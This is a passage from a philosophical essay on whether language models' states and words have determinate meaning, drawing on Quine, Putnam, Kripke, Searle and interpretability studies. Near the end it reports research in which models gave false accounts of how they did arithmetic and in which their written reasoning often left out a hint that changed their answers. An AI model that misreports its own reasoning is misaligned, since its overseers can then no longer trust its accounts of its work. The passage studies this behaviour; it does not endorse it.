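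On Goldstein and Levinstein's account, a state represents something in the world if it has the right causal and informational relation to that thing and has acquired the function of carrying information about it. Text can probably supply this relation, since cats cause people to write about cats, and what people write shapes the network. Goldstein and Levinstein add that representation doesn't always need a direct causal link. In Dennis Stampe's example, a barometer's reading represents a coming storm even though neither causes the other; a fall in air pressure causes both.

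The function is harder to come by. Take the popular belief that bats are blind. Suppose that 70 per cent of the training texts on the matter call bats blind and 30 per cent say that they can see. If a model gives "blind" the probability *q*, the average error that pretraining tries to reduce is

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

This is lowest when *q* is 0.7, and would be whether or not bats could see, as long as people kept writing the same things. Pretraining therefore favours a state that tracks what people write about bats' eyesight over one that tracks bats' eyesight.

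Coelho Mollo and Millière look to posttraining because it can reward factual accuracy. When people rank a chatbot's replies partly for accuracy, a reply that calls bats blind should rank lower. The algorithm then keeps and strengthens inner states because they contribute to true answers. By the same reasoning as with the frog, a state that contributes to true answers about bats acquires the function of carrying information about bats, and it is mistaken when it leads to "blind".

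One could object that raters prefer what they *believe* to be true. If most of them think that bats are blind, posttraining will favour a state that tracks their opinion. The objection has less force where a computer checks the answer. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so training that rewards passing programs selects states for their contribution to actually passing. But this kind of training mostly concerns mathematics and code, and has little effect on a network's states about other subjects, such as bats.

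Goldstein and Levinstein think a model can have representations before posttraining. They argue that pretraining already involves enough selection, because it preserves weights that reduce prediction error, much as evolution preserves traits that help an animal reproduce. They don't see why it should matter that training adjusts weights in a chosen direction while mutations are random.

By itself, this shows only that the network's states have *some* function, and Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the function is to predict text. But the comparison with animals suggests a better argument. Natural selection favours frogs that leave descendants, but the state in a frog's brain has the function of detecting flies, because that is how it helped frogs leave descendants. Likewise, a network's state might have the function of tracking the world, if that is how it helps to predict text. This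 is plausible when writers are mostly right, as they are about the capital of Spain, and implausible when they are mostly wrong, as in the invented case of the bats. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that some models can have states that refer to the world, in limited domains, without any training on human feedback. So the two sides may differ mainly over how often pretraining is enough to produce such states.

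### Content from conceptual role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill proposed in 2022 that an account of meaning should not start with reference. As Millière and Buckner summarise their argument, "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, though the first has no clear referent and nobody has built the second. Such concepts get their meaning from their relations to other concepts. For example, a perpetual motion machine is a machine, would need no fuel, and would break the laws of physics. People's writing reflects these relations, so a network could learn them from text alone.

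The proposal fits logical words best, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's comparison of "and" with an electronic switch is aimed at just those words. Engineers call the switch an AND-gate. It behaves like this:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

If high voltage stands for "true" and low voltage for "false", the gate computes "and". If low voltage stands for "true" instead, the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the same gate computes "or". Nothing about the gate makes either reading the correct one, which supports Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that structure alone isn't enough for conjunction.

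The example undermines the claim that a truth table gives "and" its meaning, but conceptual role includes more than a truth table. Someone who accepts "It's cold and wet" goes on to accept "It's cold", takes a coat, and tells other people to do the same. Someone who accepts "It's cold or wet" doesn't. To accept a sentence is to rely on it in this way, and the gate does nothing comparable with either voltage. If a system relies on some of its states in this way and draws conclusions from them, the two readings are no longer equally good.

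This reply makes the theory more demanding. Millière and Buckner point out that in Ned Block's version, conceptual roles connect what a creature perceives with what it does. They think language models don't perceive or act in any straightforward sense. A chatbot with a camera and tools comes closer to doing both. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, mention a system that deletes a file and then can't open it, which gives it feedback on its use of the words "delete" and "file". They add that the feedback mostly arrives as more text and changes the network's weights only if developers use it for further training.

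Two experiments from 2022 with GPT-3, a model that learned only from text, suggest how role and reference might work together. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave it examples that paired names of reddish colours with the three numbers that computers use to specify a colour. It could then name blues quite well from their numbers. In the other experiment, they showed it grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples of "north" and "east", and it could then apply "south" and "west". It still succeeded when they rotated the whole scheme, so it can't simply have been relying on memorised pairings. It failed when they scrambled the scheme. The model apparently had the colours and directions in the right arrangement already, and a few examples were enough to link that arrangement to the numbers and grids. But the numbers and grids are also symbols, and they stand for light and space only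 because people have decided that they do.

It is also unclear how much of a concept's role counts toward its meaning. If the whole role counts, a person who learns that bats can see no longer means quite the same thing by "bat", and perhaps no two people mean the same thing by any word. If only part of the role counts, someone has to say which part.

### A model of a board and a model of Manhattan

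In the best-known test for inner representations, published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. The network learned to produce legal moves, and the researchers could use probes to identify from its inner states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they changed those states so that the probes indicated a different board, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

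These first probes were complex enough to raise the old suspicion that they were computing the state of the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. Later in the year, Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of that suspicion by showing that much simpler probes also worked if they classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The network did represent the board, but in different terms from those the researchers first looked for.

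Later work complicated this result. By 2024, researchers had found that the network's moves depended partly on a large collection of narrow rules, some of which conflicted, rather than on a few general ones. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks have a consistent picture of their domain. An Othello network trained on random games passed, but one trained on championship games failed. They also trained networks on taxi rides in Manhattan. These networks predicted the next turn almost perfectly but did badly when the experimenters forced detours, and their predictions implied a street map full of impossible streets and flyovers. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since random games cover the full range of Othello play, while good players and sensible taxi drivers keep to a small part of what is possible.

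Text written by people has more in common with the taxi rides. It is therefore important that some of the evidence now comes from models trained on ordinary text. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot of the time. They traced which features, or patterns of activity that respond to one recognisable thing, led to which others on the way from a prompt to a reply. Goldstein and Levinstein and van Duijn and colleagues both describe the results:

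- When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words became active at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second. If the experimenters suppressed the planned word or put in another, the second line came out differently.
- The model answered some factual questions by combining facts that it had stored separately, as people do when they work out the capital of the state that contains Dallas.
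- Many of the same features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate machinery for each language came in mainly at the end.

The couplet is strong evidence that the model uses the feature, but the feature represents a word the model is about to write, so it shows little about whether the model has thoughts about Madrid or bats. The third result matters more here. Next-token probabilities don't show that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid es la capital de España" have the same content, but a state that is active for both and helps to produce either is something inside the network that the two sentences share. A representationalist would expect a thought to be like that. The evidence comes from selected examples in one model, studied by the company that made it. It also leaves open whether the sentences share a content about a city or a pattern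 that happens to be the same in several languages.

### The Chinese Room

The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols according to their shapes could never amount to understanding what they mean. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese writing, and he follows the book's English instructions for which characters to write in return. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything that a computer running the same program would do, Searle concluded that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either.

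Defenders of the *systems reply* agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese. But they argue that he is only one part of a system, which also includes the rule book and scrap paper, and that the whole system might understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

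Even if a man who has memorised rules for replying to Chinese messages doesn't understand Chinese, something in him might. Suppose he is sitting in a draught and someone hands him a note asking in Chinese whether he would like the window shut. Following the rules, he writes the Chinese for "Yes, please, I'm freezing" without knowing what he has agreed to. His knowledge that he is cold plays no part in the answer. He seems to have two sets of states, one that guides his life and another that guides his Chinese replies, and asking him what he understands tells us only about the first.

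The same example makes it doubtful that the second set is about windows or cold at all. One response, the *robot reply*, is that the program would understand if it controlled a robot that could see windows and shut them. Searle answered that the pictures from the robot's camera would reach the man in the room as more symbols. The man would send back other symbols, which would move the robot's arms without his knowing it.

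That is right about the man, but according to the systems reply, his lack of understanding doesn't settle whether the whole system understands. The systems and robot replies are stronger together. If some state of the whole robot reliably responds to open windows, makes the robot shut them, and exists because it has been useful for that purpose, then it meets the conditions for representing open windows, whatever the man thinks he is doing. Whether the original room contains such states depends on the rule book, which Searle doesn't specify. A book that only listed replies would make the room work like Block's machine, while one that required the man to keep a sketch of the street up to date and consult it before answering would make the room more like the Othello network.

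Searle wouldn't have accepted this. He thought that understanding depends on the particular causal powers of brains, and that a program simulating a brain doesn't understand anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. If he meant that understanding must be conscious, tests for representations can't refute him, because they don't test for consciousness.

### What understanding would require

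Coelho Mollo and Millière complain that Searle never explains what he means by understanding. A representationalist can explain at least part of what understanding is. To understand "A bat is stuck in the window", a system must form a state with that content from the words, and be able to use the state for more than repeating the sentence. It might infer that the bat will need help to get out, or that a photograph showing the window empty must be from another day.

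Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a 2026 proposal by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz that distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, a system has features for things like bats and windows. At the next, it tracks facts that connect them, such as this bat being in that window. At the highest, it has found a compact principle that links many facts, so it doesn't have to store them one by one. The networks trained on taxi rides had a good deal of the second level and little of the third.

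Other findings suggest that language models' understanding has been patchy at the upper levels. "The Reversal Curse" reports that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't supply A when given B. For example, they could name a celebrity's parent but often couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent. They had no trouble when the fact was in the prompt, so the problem was how training had stored it. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely one. Models that reason step by step do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects them. In a study from 2025, models correctly defined the rhyme scheme ABAB and then failed to apply it in ways that would be bizarre in a person who could give the definition.

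People also store facts in one direction and overlook misprints in predictable sentences, so none of these failures proves a lack of understanding. The rhyme scheme failure is the most telling because, on the representationalist's account, a state that produces a definition but doesn't influence the writing of a poem plays only a very small part of the role the concept should have.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that states which refer to the world may be an important step towards understanding but are unlikely to be sufficient for it, and they don't claim that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what the point of establishing reference is if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that a system without such states has nothing in it that could be right or wrong about bats, so the question of whether it understands sentences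 about them doesn't arise.

Not every representation is a thought. A frog's fly detector is a representation, but few people would say that the frog is thinking that there's a fly. Fodor, who held that sentences get their content from thoughts, also required that mental representations interact roughly as thoughts do in ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein believe that language models meet this requirement to some extent, but that beliefs and desires also involve stable dispositions to act. They think the way models play games suggests such dispositions but doesn't settle the question.

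### When words express an inner state

Suppose that a system does have thoughts of this kind. It still doesn't follow that its words express them. A representationalist can say that a system fully expresses the thought that *p* in words when

1. it is in a state with the content that *p*;
2. that state brings about words that say that *p*;
3. it does so *because* it has that content.

People often express thoughts without fully meeting this condition. The boy in Palo Alto left out the place, and the quiz contestant expressed a thought about cats with a sentence about rats. But the condition describes the straightforward case, and the Madrid reply would have to be such a case if it expresses the thought that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

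A liar who knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain but says "Barcelona" fails the second clause. So does a network that represents Madrid as the capital but produces "Madrid" only because the user has just mentioned it.

The third clause is needed because a state's effects can be unrelated to its content. In an example of Dretske's, a soprano's high notes shatter a glass, but the meaning of her words plays no part in breaking it. Similarly, a state that represented Madrid as the capital might raise the probability of every word that starts with "Mad". It would produce the right answer, but it would raise the probability of "Madagascar" just as much.

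Researchers could test for an inner state with its own content by changing that content and leaving the question as it is. If they made the state represent Barcelona as the capital of Spain, the system should answer "Barcelona" whether asked in English or Spanish, and its plan for visiting the parliament should take the user to Barcelona. A state that only happened to affect a few words wouldn't change all of these responses together.

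Content could help explain a network's output even though each step of the calculation involves only numbers. Dretske argued that when an animal learns, an inner state becomes connected to a certain movement because of what the state indicates, so what it indicates explains why it now causes that movement. Similarly, if training connected a state in a network to the word "Madrid" because the state carried information about which city is Spain's capital, then the state's content helps explain why the word appears.

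The condition is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. She implicitly intends to say that an animal is stuck in the window, and this intention consists in her thought explaining her words. A network that met the condition would have the same sort of implicit intention, but it would not thereby intend anyone to recognise what it was trying to say.

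## Whether anything fixes one content rather than another

If a state of a network is the thought that Madrid is the capital of Spain, it must have that content and not some other. Content is determinate when there is a fact of the matter about which content a state has. Quine, Putnam and Kripke each gave an argument that seems to show there is no such fact, even for people. These arguments apply to thoughts as well as sentences, so the problem they raise differs from the one with "It's raining", where the boy's thought could supply the place that the sentence left out.

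### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider knows. In the scene, retold in *Concept Alignment* (2024), a native speaker says "gavagai" and points to a rabbit in the grass, and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and legs still on the animal. Anyone who points at a rabbit also points at some of these parts, so both translations fit this scene and every later sighting of a rabbit equally well.

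The linguist might point to an ear and then a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" would favour "rabbit" over "rabbit part" only if the native expression he uses for "is the same as" does mean that. If it means "belongs to the same animal as", someone who is talking about rabbit parts will also say "yes".

Nimtz (2005) explains that Quine's thesis denies that there are any facts about what the words refer to, and that it doesn't depend on vagueness or ambiguity. So Quine wasn't saying that the linguist can't find out what they refer to. He came to think that "indeterminacy of reference" was a better name for the thesis than "inscrutability".

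This makes one comparison with AI misleading. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) treats a computer vision system whose label "wolf" turned out to designate snow as a case of Quine's problem. But a photograph of a wolf on grass would distinguish wolves from snow, so there was a fact that the engineers didn't know. Photographs can't distinguish a rabbit from its parts in this way, because any photograph of a rabbit also shows its parts.

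According to *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024), Quine thought that language first makes contact with the world through observation sentences, which people accept when something stimulates their senses in the right way. People can share these sentences because evolution gave them similar ways of judging resemblance. Reference comes later, with words like "every", "it" and "that". A model trained only on text has plenty of these words but no observation sentences. A camera would give it something to respond to, but it might still group scenes by whether they contain snow, as the wolf detector did.

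### Three cities

Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, illustrates Hilary Putnam's argument with three words and five individuals, but three cities are enough. Suppose that only Madrid, Barcelona and Lisbon exist, and that a language has a name for each and two other expressions. A permutation rearranges the objects so that each takes the place of exactly one. In this example, Barcelona takes the place of Madrid, Lisbon takes the place of Barcelona, and Madrid takes the place of Lisbon.

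| Expression | Ordinary reading | Rearranged reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Madrid" | Madrid | Barcelona |
| "Barcelona" | Barcelona | Lisbon |
| "Lisbon" | Lisbon | Madrid |
| "is a capital" | Madrid, Lisbon | Barcelona, Madrid |
| "is west of" | Lisbon–Madrid, Madrid–Barcelona, Lisbon–Barcelona | Madrid–Barcelona, Barcelona–Lisbon, Madrid–Lisbon |

"Madrid is a capital" is true on both the ordinary and the rearranged reading. On the rearranged reading, "Madrid" refers to Barcelona, which is on the new list for "is a capital". "Barcelona is a capital" is false on both readings. On the rearranged one, "Barcelona" refers to Lisbon, which isn't on the new list. "Lisbon is west of Madrid" is true on both.

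This is no accident. Write π(*a*) for the object that takes the place of *a*, and π[*F*] for the objects that take the places of the things in a set *F*. Then

$$\pi(a) \in \pi[F] \iff a \in F$$

So every sentence that applies a predicate to a name keeps its truth value, and the same reasoning works for relations. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts. The truth value of a sentence with "every" or "some" depends on all the objects, and the permutation uses each object exactly once. Every sentence of the language therefore keeps its truth value, however long it is. Someone who knew which sentences were true couldn't work out from that alone what the names refer to.

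In Putnam's version, "cat" might apply to cherries. PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* notes that he didn't accept this conclusion. He used it to attack metaphysical realism, the view that even a theory that passed every possible test might be false of the world. Donald Davidson did accept it. Williams (2012) explains in *Davidson on reference* that Davidson thought there is no fact about what our words refer to, and that reference is only a device for stating the conditions in which sentences are true.

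Those conditions can also stay the same under the rearrangement. If Spain moved its capital to Barcelona, "Madrid is a capital" would become false on the ordinary reading. We can take the rearranged "is a capital" to mean "has taken the place of a capital in the rearrangement". Barcelona has taken the place of Madrid, which would no longer be a capital, so the sentence would become false on this reading too. If the content of a sentence is only what makes it true or false, Putnam's argument does not affect that content. But we also expect the thought that Madrid is a capital to be about Madrid, and the argument calls that into question.

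### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's argument, which he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein and published in 1982, concerns the content of whole sentences. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply it to language models. Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant *quus*:

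$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If so, she should have answered 5. All her past sums fit both functions. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks which fact about her makes it true that she meant *plus*.

She could reply that she would have said 125 last year too if anyone had asked. Barman and colleagues object that she can't know whether she has a disposition to add or to "quadd". But she might have the disposition without knowing it. Kripke's better objection is that people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. If she means whatever function her answers would follow, she can never get a sum wrong.

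The same difficulty affects tests on machines. Barman and colleagues gave language models an addition rule and asked them to apply it digit by digit. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, got 90 per cent of five-digit sums right but only 39 per cent of 35-digit sums. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit answers came with a correct record of the steps. In another test, the models first wrote a general formula for a word problem. For example, someone who collects *a* eggs, eats *b*, bakes with *c* and sells the rest at *d* dollars each earns (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d* dollars. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 problems. It then solved 181 of those problems with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the most extreme numbers.

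These results show that the model was unreliable at carrying out rules it could state, but not that it meant something other than addition, since people also do worse on longer sums. A perfect score wouldn't have refuted the sceptic either, because some quus-like function differs from addition only beyond the largest sum tested. Even the right formula doesn't rule out other meanings, because its minus sign can be given a deviant interpretation.

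### Training on English*

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use English*, an imaginary language whose speakers write the same strings as we do but mean different things by them, to raise the question for machines. A model trained on English* would end up the same as one trained on English, so one might infer that nothing makes a model's words English rather than English*.

It is hard to say what the speakers of English* would be talking about. Suppose "rain" means sunshine and "umbrella" means sunglasses. "People carry umbrellas in case it rains" still makes sense, but "Rain fills reservoirs" is false, and people who mostly write the truth wouldn't keep writing it. Rearranging the references of all the words together, as with the three cities, is one way to keep the strings the same, but then the sentences are true in the same circumstances as ours. Otherwise the speakers must be hugely mistaken or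 live in a different world.

But the world around a human brain could also be different. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, uses cases like Twin Earth to argue that such differences can change what people mean. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, discusses a more extreme case, in which a brain has always been in a vat and a computer supplies its experiences. The brain thinks "I am in Vienna". On a causal theory of reference, it needn't be mistaken, because its "Vienna" refers to the part of the computer program that caused it to use the name. We can imagine this brain is exactly like that of someone who lives in Vienna.

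If a system lacks determinate content whenever the same internal states could have had different contents, then people lack it too. Externalists deny that this possibility makes content indeterminate. They say the network trained on English has English contents and its twin has English* contents because their histories differ, just as the resident of Vienna thinks about Vienna and the brain in the vat doesn't.

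Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the resident *intends* to speak English. But her intention is also a state of her brain, so what she intends could change if her surroundings changed while her brain stayed the same. Lewis says that starting with mental attitudes rather than language would only move the problem.

The externalist still has to say which causal histories fix content. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner warn that an indirect causal link through training data doesn't guarantee a connection with the right things. They add that Putnam required speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as other people. So although the argument from English* doesn't show that a model lacks determinate content, the model may still lack it.

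### What could rule out the rivals

*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) observes that the same string of bits can be decoded as a picture or a sound, and suggests that the relations among a system's states could make their content less ambiguous. Relations exclude some readings. If one state stands to another as capital to country, a reading that ignores this is worse than one that respects it. But as the example of the three cities shows, the references of names and relations can be rearranged together, so relational structure alone can't exclude every rival reading.

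Causal history excludes many more interpretations, since cats, not cherries, have mostly caused people to use the word "cat". Putnam objected that someone who says causes determine reference has only added another sentence to her theory, and we can reinterpret "cause" along with everything else. Lewis replied that a word's reference has to conform to the causal facts themselves, not just make a sentence about causes true. Similarly, screws hold up a shelf whatever anyone means by "screws". Lewis's reply is convincing, and it can apply to language models as well as people, since cats also helped cause the texts about cats. But whenever a rabbit causes someone to say "rabbit", its undetached parts are there too, so causal history doesn't obviously determine whether the word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts.

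Selected function has a similar limit. Selection can explain why a frog's state represents flies rather than flies-or-bees, but frogs that caught flies also caught undetached fly parts, so selection doesn't explain why the state represents flies rather than those parts. Training can likewise give a network's states functions, but rewarding correct sums of up to 20 digits doesn't distinguish addition from a function that first gives different answers at 21 digits.

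Lewis thought that the world itself helps fix what words refer to. He took from G. H. Merrill the idea that some things and classes are better candidates for reference than others because they correspond to real similarities in nature. Silver things form a better class than metal things, and metal things a better one than green things. *Grue* things are worse again, where something is grue if, say, it is green and first examined before some date, or blue and not examined before then. All of these are far better than an utterly miscellaneous collection. For Lewis, the correct interpretation best balances choosing natural referents with making what people say true.

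Lewis's appeal to naturalness gives some reason to prefer plus to quus, which needs an arbitrary exception. It also counts against rearranged readings, on which "is a capital" needs a much longer definition. It could apply equally to a language model's words, because naturalness belongs to the referents and not to whoever refers to them. But Lewis conceded in a footnote that undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible as referents than rabbits, if at all. His proposal also requires objective degrees of naturalness, which Putnam called "spooky".

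Davidson was less worried about the rival schemes of reference that remain. He thought they describe the same facts about speakers, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, but there is still a fact about how cold it has to be.

*On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) examines whether Davidson's comparison works for indeterminacy of truth as well as of reference. The comparison fits the three cities, because both readings make the same sentences true. It doesn't fit quus, because the woman's answer of 125 is right on one interpretation and wrong on the other, and converting between scales doesn't remove that difference. The comparison would help in the case of a language model only if the model's sentences already had truth conditions.

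### Determinate words and determinate thoughts

Kripke himself solved the sceptic's puzzle by saying that a community settles what counts as correct. If a child says that 68 plus 57 is 5, a teacher corrects her, and she has to answer as others do before they accept that she means addition. This works for sums that people can check. But a community is finite too, and nobody will ever add numbers too long to write down. For those, the community's practice can't settle what counts as correct without something like Lewis's natural properties.

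If a community can give the word "plus" a determinate meaning, it can do the same for a word that a machine produces. Putnam points out in *Reason, truth and history* (1981) that the printed words "Winston Churchill" represent Churchill in our community although they look nothing like him. Similarly, "125" on a pocket calculator's display refers to a definite number because of how people use numerals, but nobody infers from this that the calculator has a thought about that number.

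A thought is determinate only if something about the thinker makes it so. The thinker's surroundings may contribute, as they do for Burge's arthritis patient, but the thinker must also stand in the right relation to them. A chatbot could therefore produce sentences with definite public meanings while nothing in it determined whether its inner states were about plus or quus.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that following a rule requires belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does, and that producing sequences which match the rule isn't enough. Barman and colleagues add that a benchmark tests a model only against a fixed record of past judgements. That is true, but users also correct chatbots during a conversation and ask them to justify their answers. The limits of benchmarks are therefore no reason to exclude such a chatbot from the practice,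 though to take part it would have to do more than change its answer whenever someone objects.

### Contents that people don't have

The arguments so far suggest that a model's states might have no definite content. Cappelen and Dever instead raise the possibility that an AI system's states have definite contents that people can't express. In one of their examples, a system searches medical records, weather reports and traffic data to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It finds a factor that explains the deaths but doesn't match any human category, such as a disease or a kind of violence.

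Such a system might still use English words. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an AI that outputs "Lucie is high risk" could be using our words to express its own content. If words keep their public meaning, the sentence would still mean that Lucie is high risk, but the state that produced it might track a pattern in her records that nobody has a word for. The system's words would then differ in content from its thought, as a person's can.

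Cappelen and Dever cite, as possible evidence of alien content, a 2023 project that used GPT-4 to describe what activates individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. One neuron responded to expressions of certainty, such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt", but also to "police". Another seemed related to truth, skin or sun. Only a small fraction of the descriptions captured much of what a neuron did. Cappelen and Dever don't claim that this establishes alien content, and it is weak evidence, because one neuron may help represent several familiar things. An English label would also be a poor way to recognise a concept that English lacks.

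The suggestion is more plausible if the best candidates for content are natural properties, the real similarities in nature. A system that detected such a similarity before people did could then represent it, and nothing would make the nearest human concept its content instead.

Cappelen and Dever think that we could still communicate with such a system in some sense. We might match its contents with similar ones of our own, much as someone describing a painting in words conveys some but not all of what it represents. Or we might learn the new contents by taking part in the system's practice, as a newcomer picks up a concept that her own language has no word for. An interpreter who insisted on translating everything into concepts she already had would miss these new contents.

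### Telling one Paris from another

Recent work on models considers more ordinary rival referents. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, asks how a chatbot can distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. He argues that reference works through a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, inferences, uses and corrections that together pick out a referent, rather than through a hook between one word and one thing. The profile for the French city includes the Seine and the Louvre, and a conversation about museums activates it.

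People also build profiles from perception, memory and feeling. On Rhee's account, a model at most inherits profiles from language, as numerical relations stored across its weights during training. He thinks this might give it a derivative form of reference, and counts findings about the inner workings of networks as indirect evidence.

Profiles explain well how a system chooses between two cities called Paris. They don't solve Putnam's problem by themselves, because a profile consists largely of relations, and a permutation can rearrange all the related things at once. For that problem, Rhee's account depends on the causal history of the training texts.

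In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) tested whether models can find the referent of a description. They invented groups of six people, listed who was whose friend, enemy, parent or child, and asked questions such as "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" The answer was a person, such as Felicia, in one task and the structure of the phrase, friend(parent(amber)), in the other. Human participants got the person right 82.8 per cent of the time and the structure 71.1 per cent. Five language models did better on the structure, averaging 95.0 per cent, than on the person, where they averaged 79.8 per cent.

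The models were also given longer phrases than the human participants were, but the contrast remained for phrases of the same length. Part of the contrast may come from the format, since people chose the person from a menu but had to type the formula. Evelo and colleagues conclude that people have a connection between words and the world that models lack. The experiment doesn't quite test this, because finding Felicia only required following a list from one name to the next. If the six names referred to different people, with the relations rearranged to match, "Felicia" would still be the right answer.

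### What would settle the matter

Researchers can test two candidate contents by creating a situation where only one applies, such as a wolf on grass when the candidates are wolves and snow. They still need a theory of content to interpret the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks whether a vector's content depends on what it responds to in the environment or on the behaviour it produces. If snow causes a state that makes the system print "wolf", that state might represent snow on the first view and wolves on the second.

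Knowing how the network adds would help us decide whether it represents addition. Suppose it applies the same carrying procedure to every column, however large the numbers, and training preserved this procedure because it gives correct sums. Then a wrong answer to a 35-digit sum is a malfunction, like that of a calculator with a failing battery, and there is good reason to say that the network represents addition. There is much less reason to say so if it has only separate rules for sums of familiar sizes. A sceptic could still interpret the carrying procedure as computing something other than addition, but he could do the same with what goes on in a person's head.

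No experiment could show whether a network or a brain represents rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. Anyone who thinks that people's thoughts are determinate in this respect and a model's aren't has to identify something that people have and the model lacks, and explain how it rules out the parts. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* proposes consciousness, arguing that a conscious perception of a red square can't also be a perception of a green triangle. That may be right about colours and shapes, but seeing a rabbit looks exactly like seeing its undetached parts.

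The networks trained on English and English* are identical, so nobody could tell them apart by their weights or replies. To tell which one was on an unlabelled disk, someone would have to find out who wrote its training texts and what those people were writing about.

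## Whether a model's words match what happens inside it

A network could contain a state that is definitely about the number 95, and its words could still have little to do with that state. In the 2025 study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to get its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach that method, but the researchers had found a different one in the network.

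"The sum is 95" expresses a thought if the model is in a state with that content and produces the words because of it. "I carried the 1" reports how the model reached its answer, so it is true only if the model did carry the 1. The study gives good reason to think it didn't. That doesn't count against "The sum is 95" expressing a thought, because the two calculations may well have produced a state that represents the sum as 95.

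### False reports in people

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their choices, but instead work out what would plausibly lead someone to choose as they did, much as an onlooker would.

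The shopper who says "This pair is the best" still expresses what she thinks. When she says she chose it for the knit, she also expresses a thought, because she wrongly believes that this was her reason. So a false report can express a thought, and Claude's report that it carried the 1 might express a false belief about its own method.

Claude's story might also just be the usual explanation of addition, retold in the first person. If Claude believed that it carried digits, the belief should show elsewhere. For example, it should expect to make more mistakes in sums with several carries, and give that as its reason when asked which sums to check. We have plenty of evidence of this kind about shoppers, but the addition study didn't test for it in Claude.

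### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained its addition afterwards, but models that reason step by step write their reasoning first, so the text can contribute to the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such text mentions what changed the answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. In the cases where the model switched to the hinted option, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and R1's 39 per cent.

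Those figures cover two models from early 2025. Their written reasoning often left out an important cause of their answers, which makes it an unreliable report. But a step that leaves out the hint can still express something. If a model writes "Option C fits the symptoms", it might represent C as fitting the symptoms, even if it would never have considered C without the professor's hint.

Other results raise a more basic doubt about whether the steps express anything. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of the written steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is right. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. Their written steps must have helped in some way that didn't depend on the words' ordinary meaning. Similarly, a person can use a meaningless jingle to remember a phone number, and nobody would take the jingle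 to express a thought about the number.

### Detecting a planted concept

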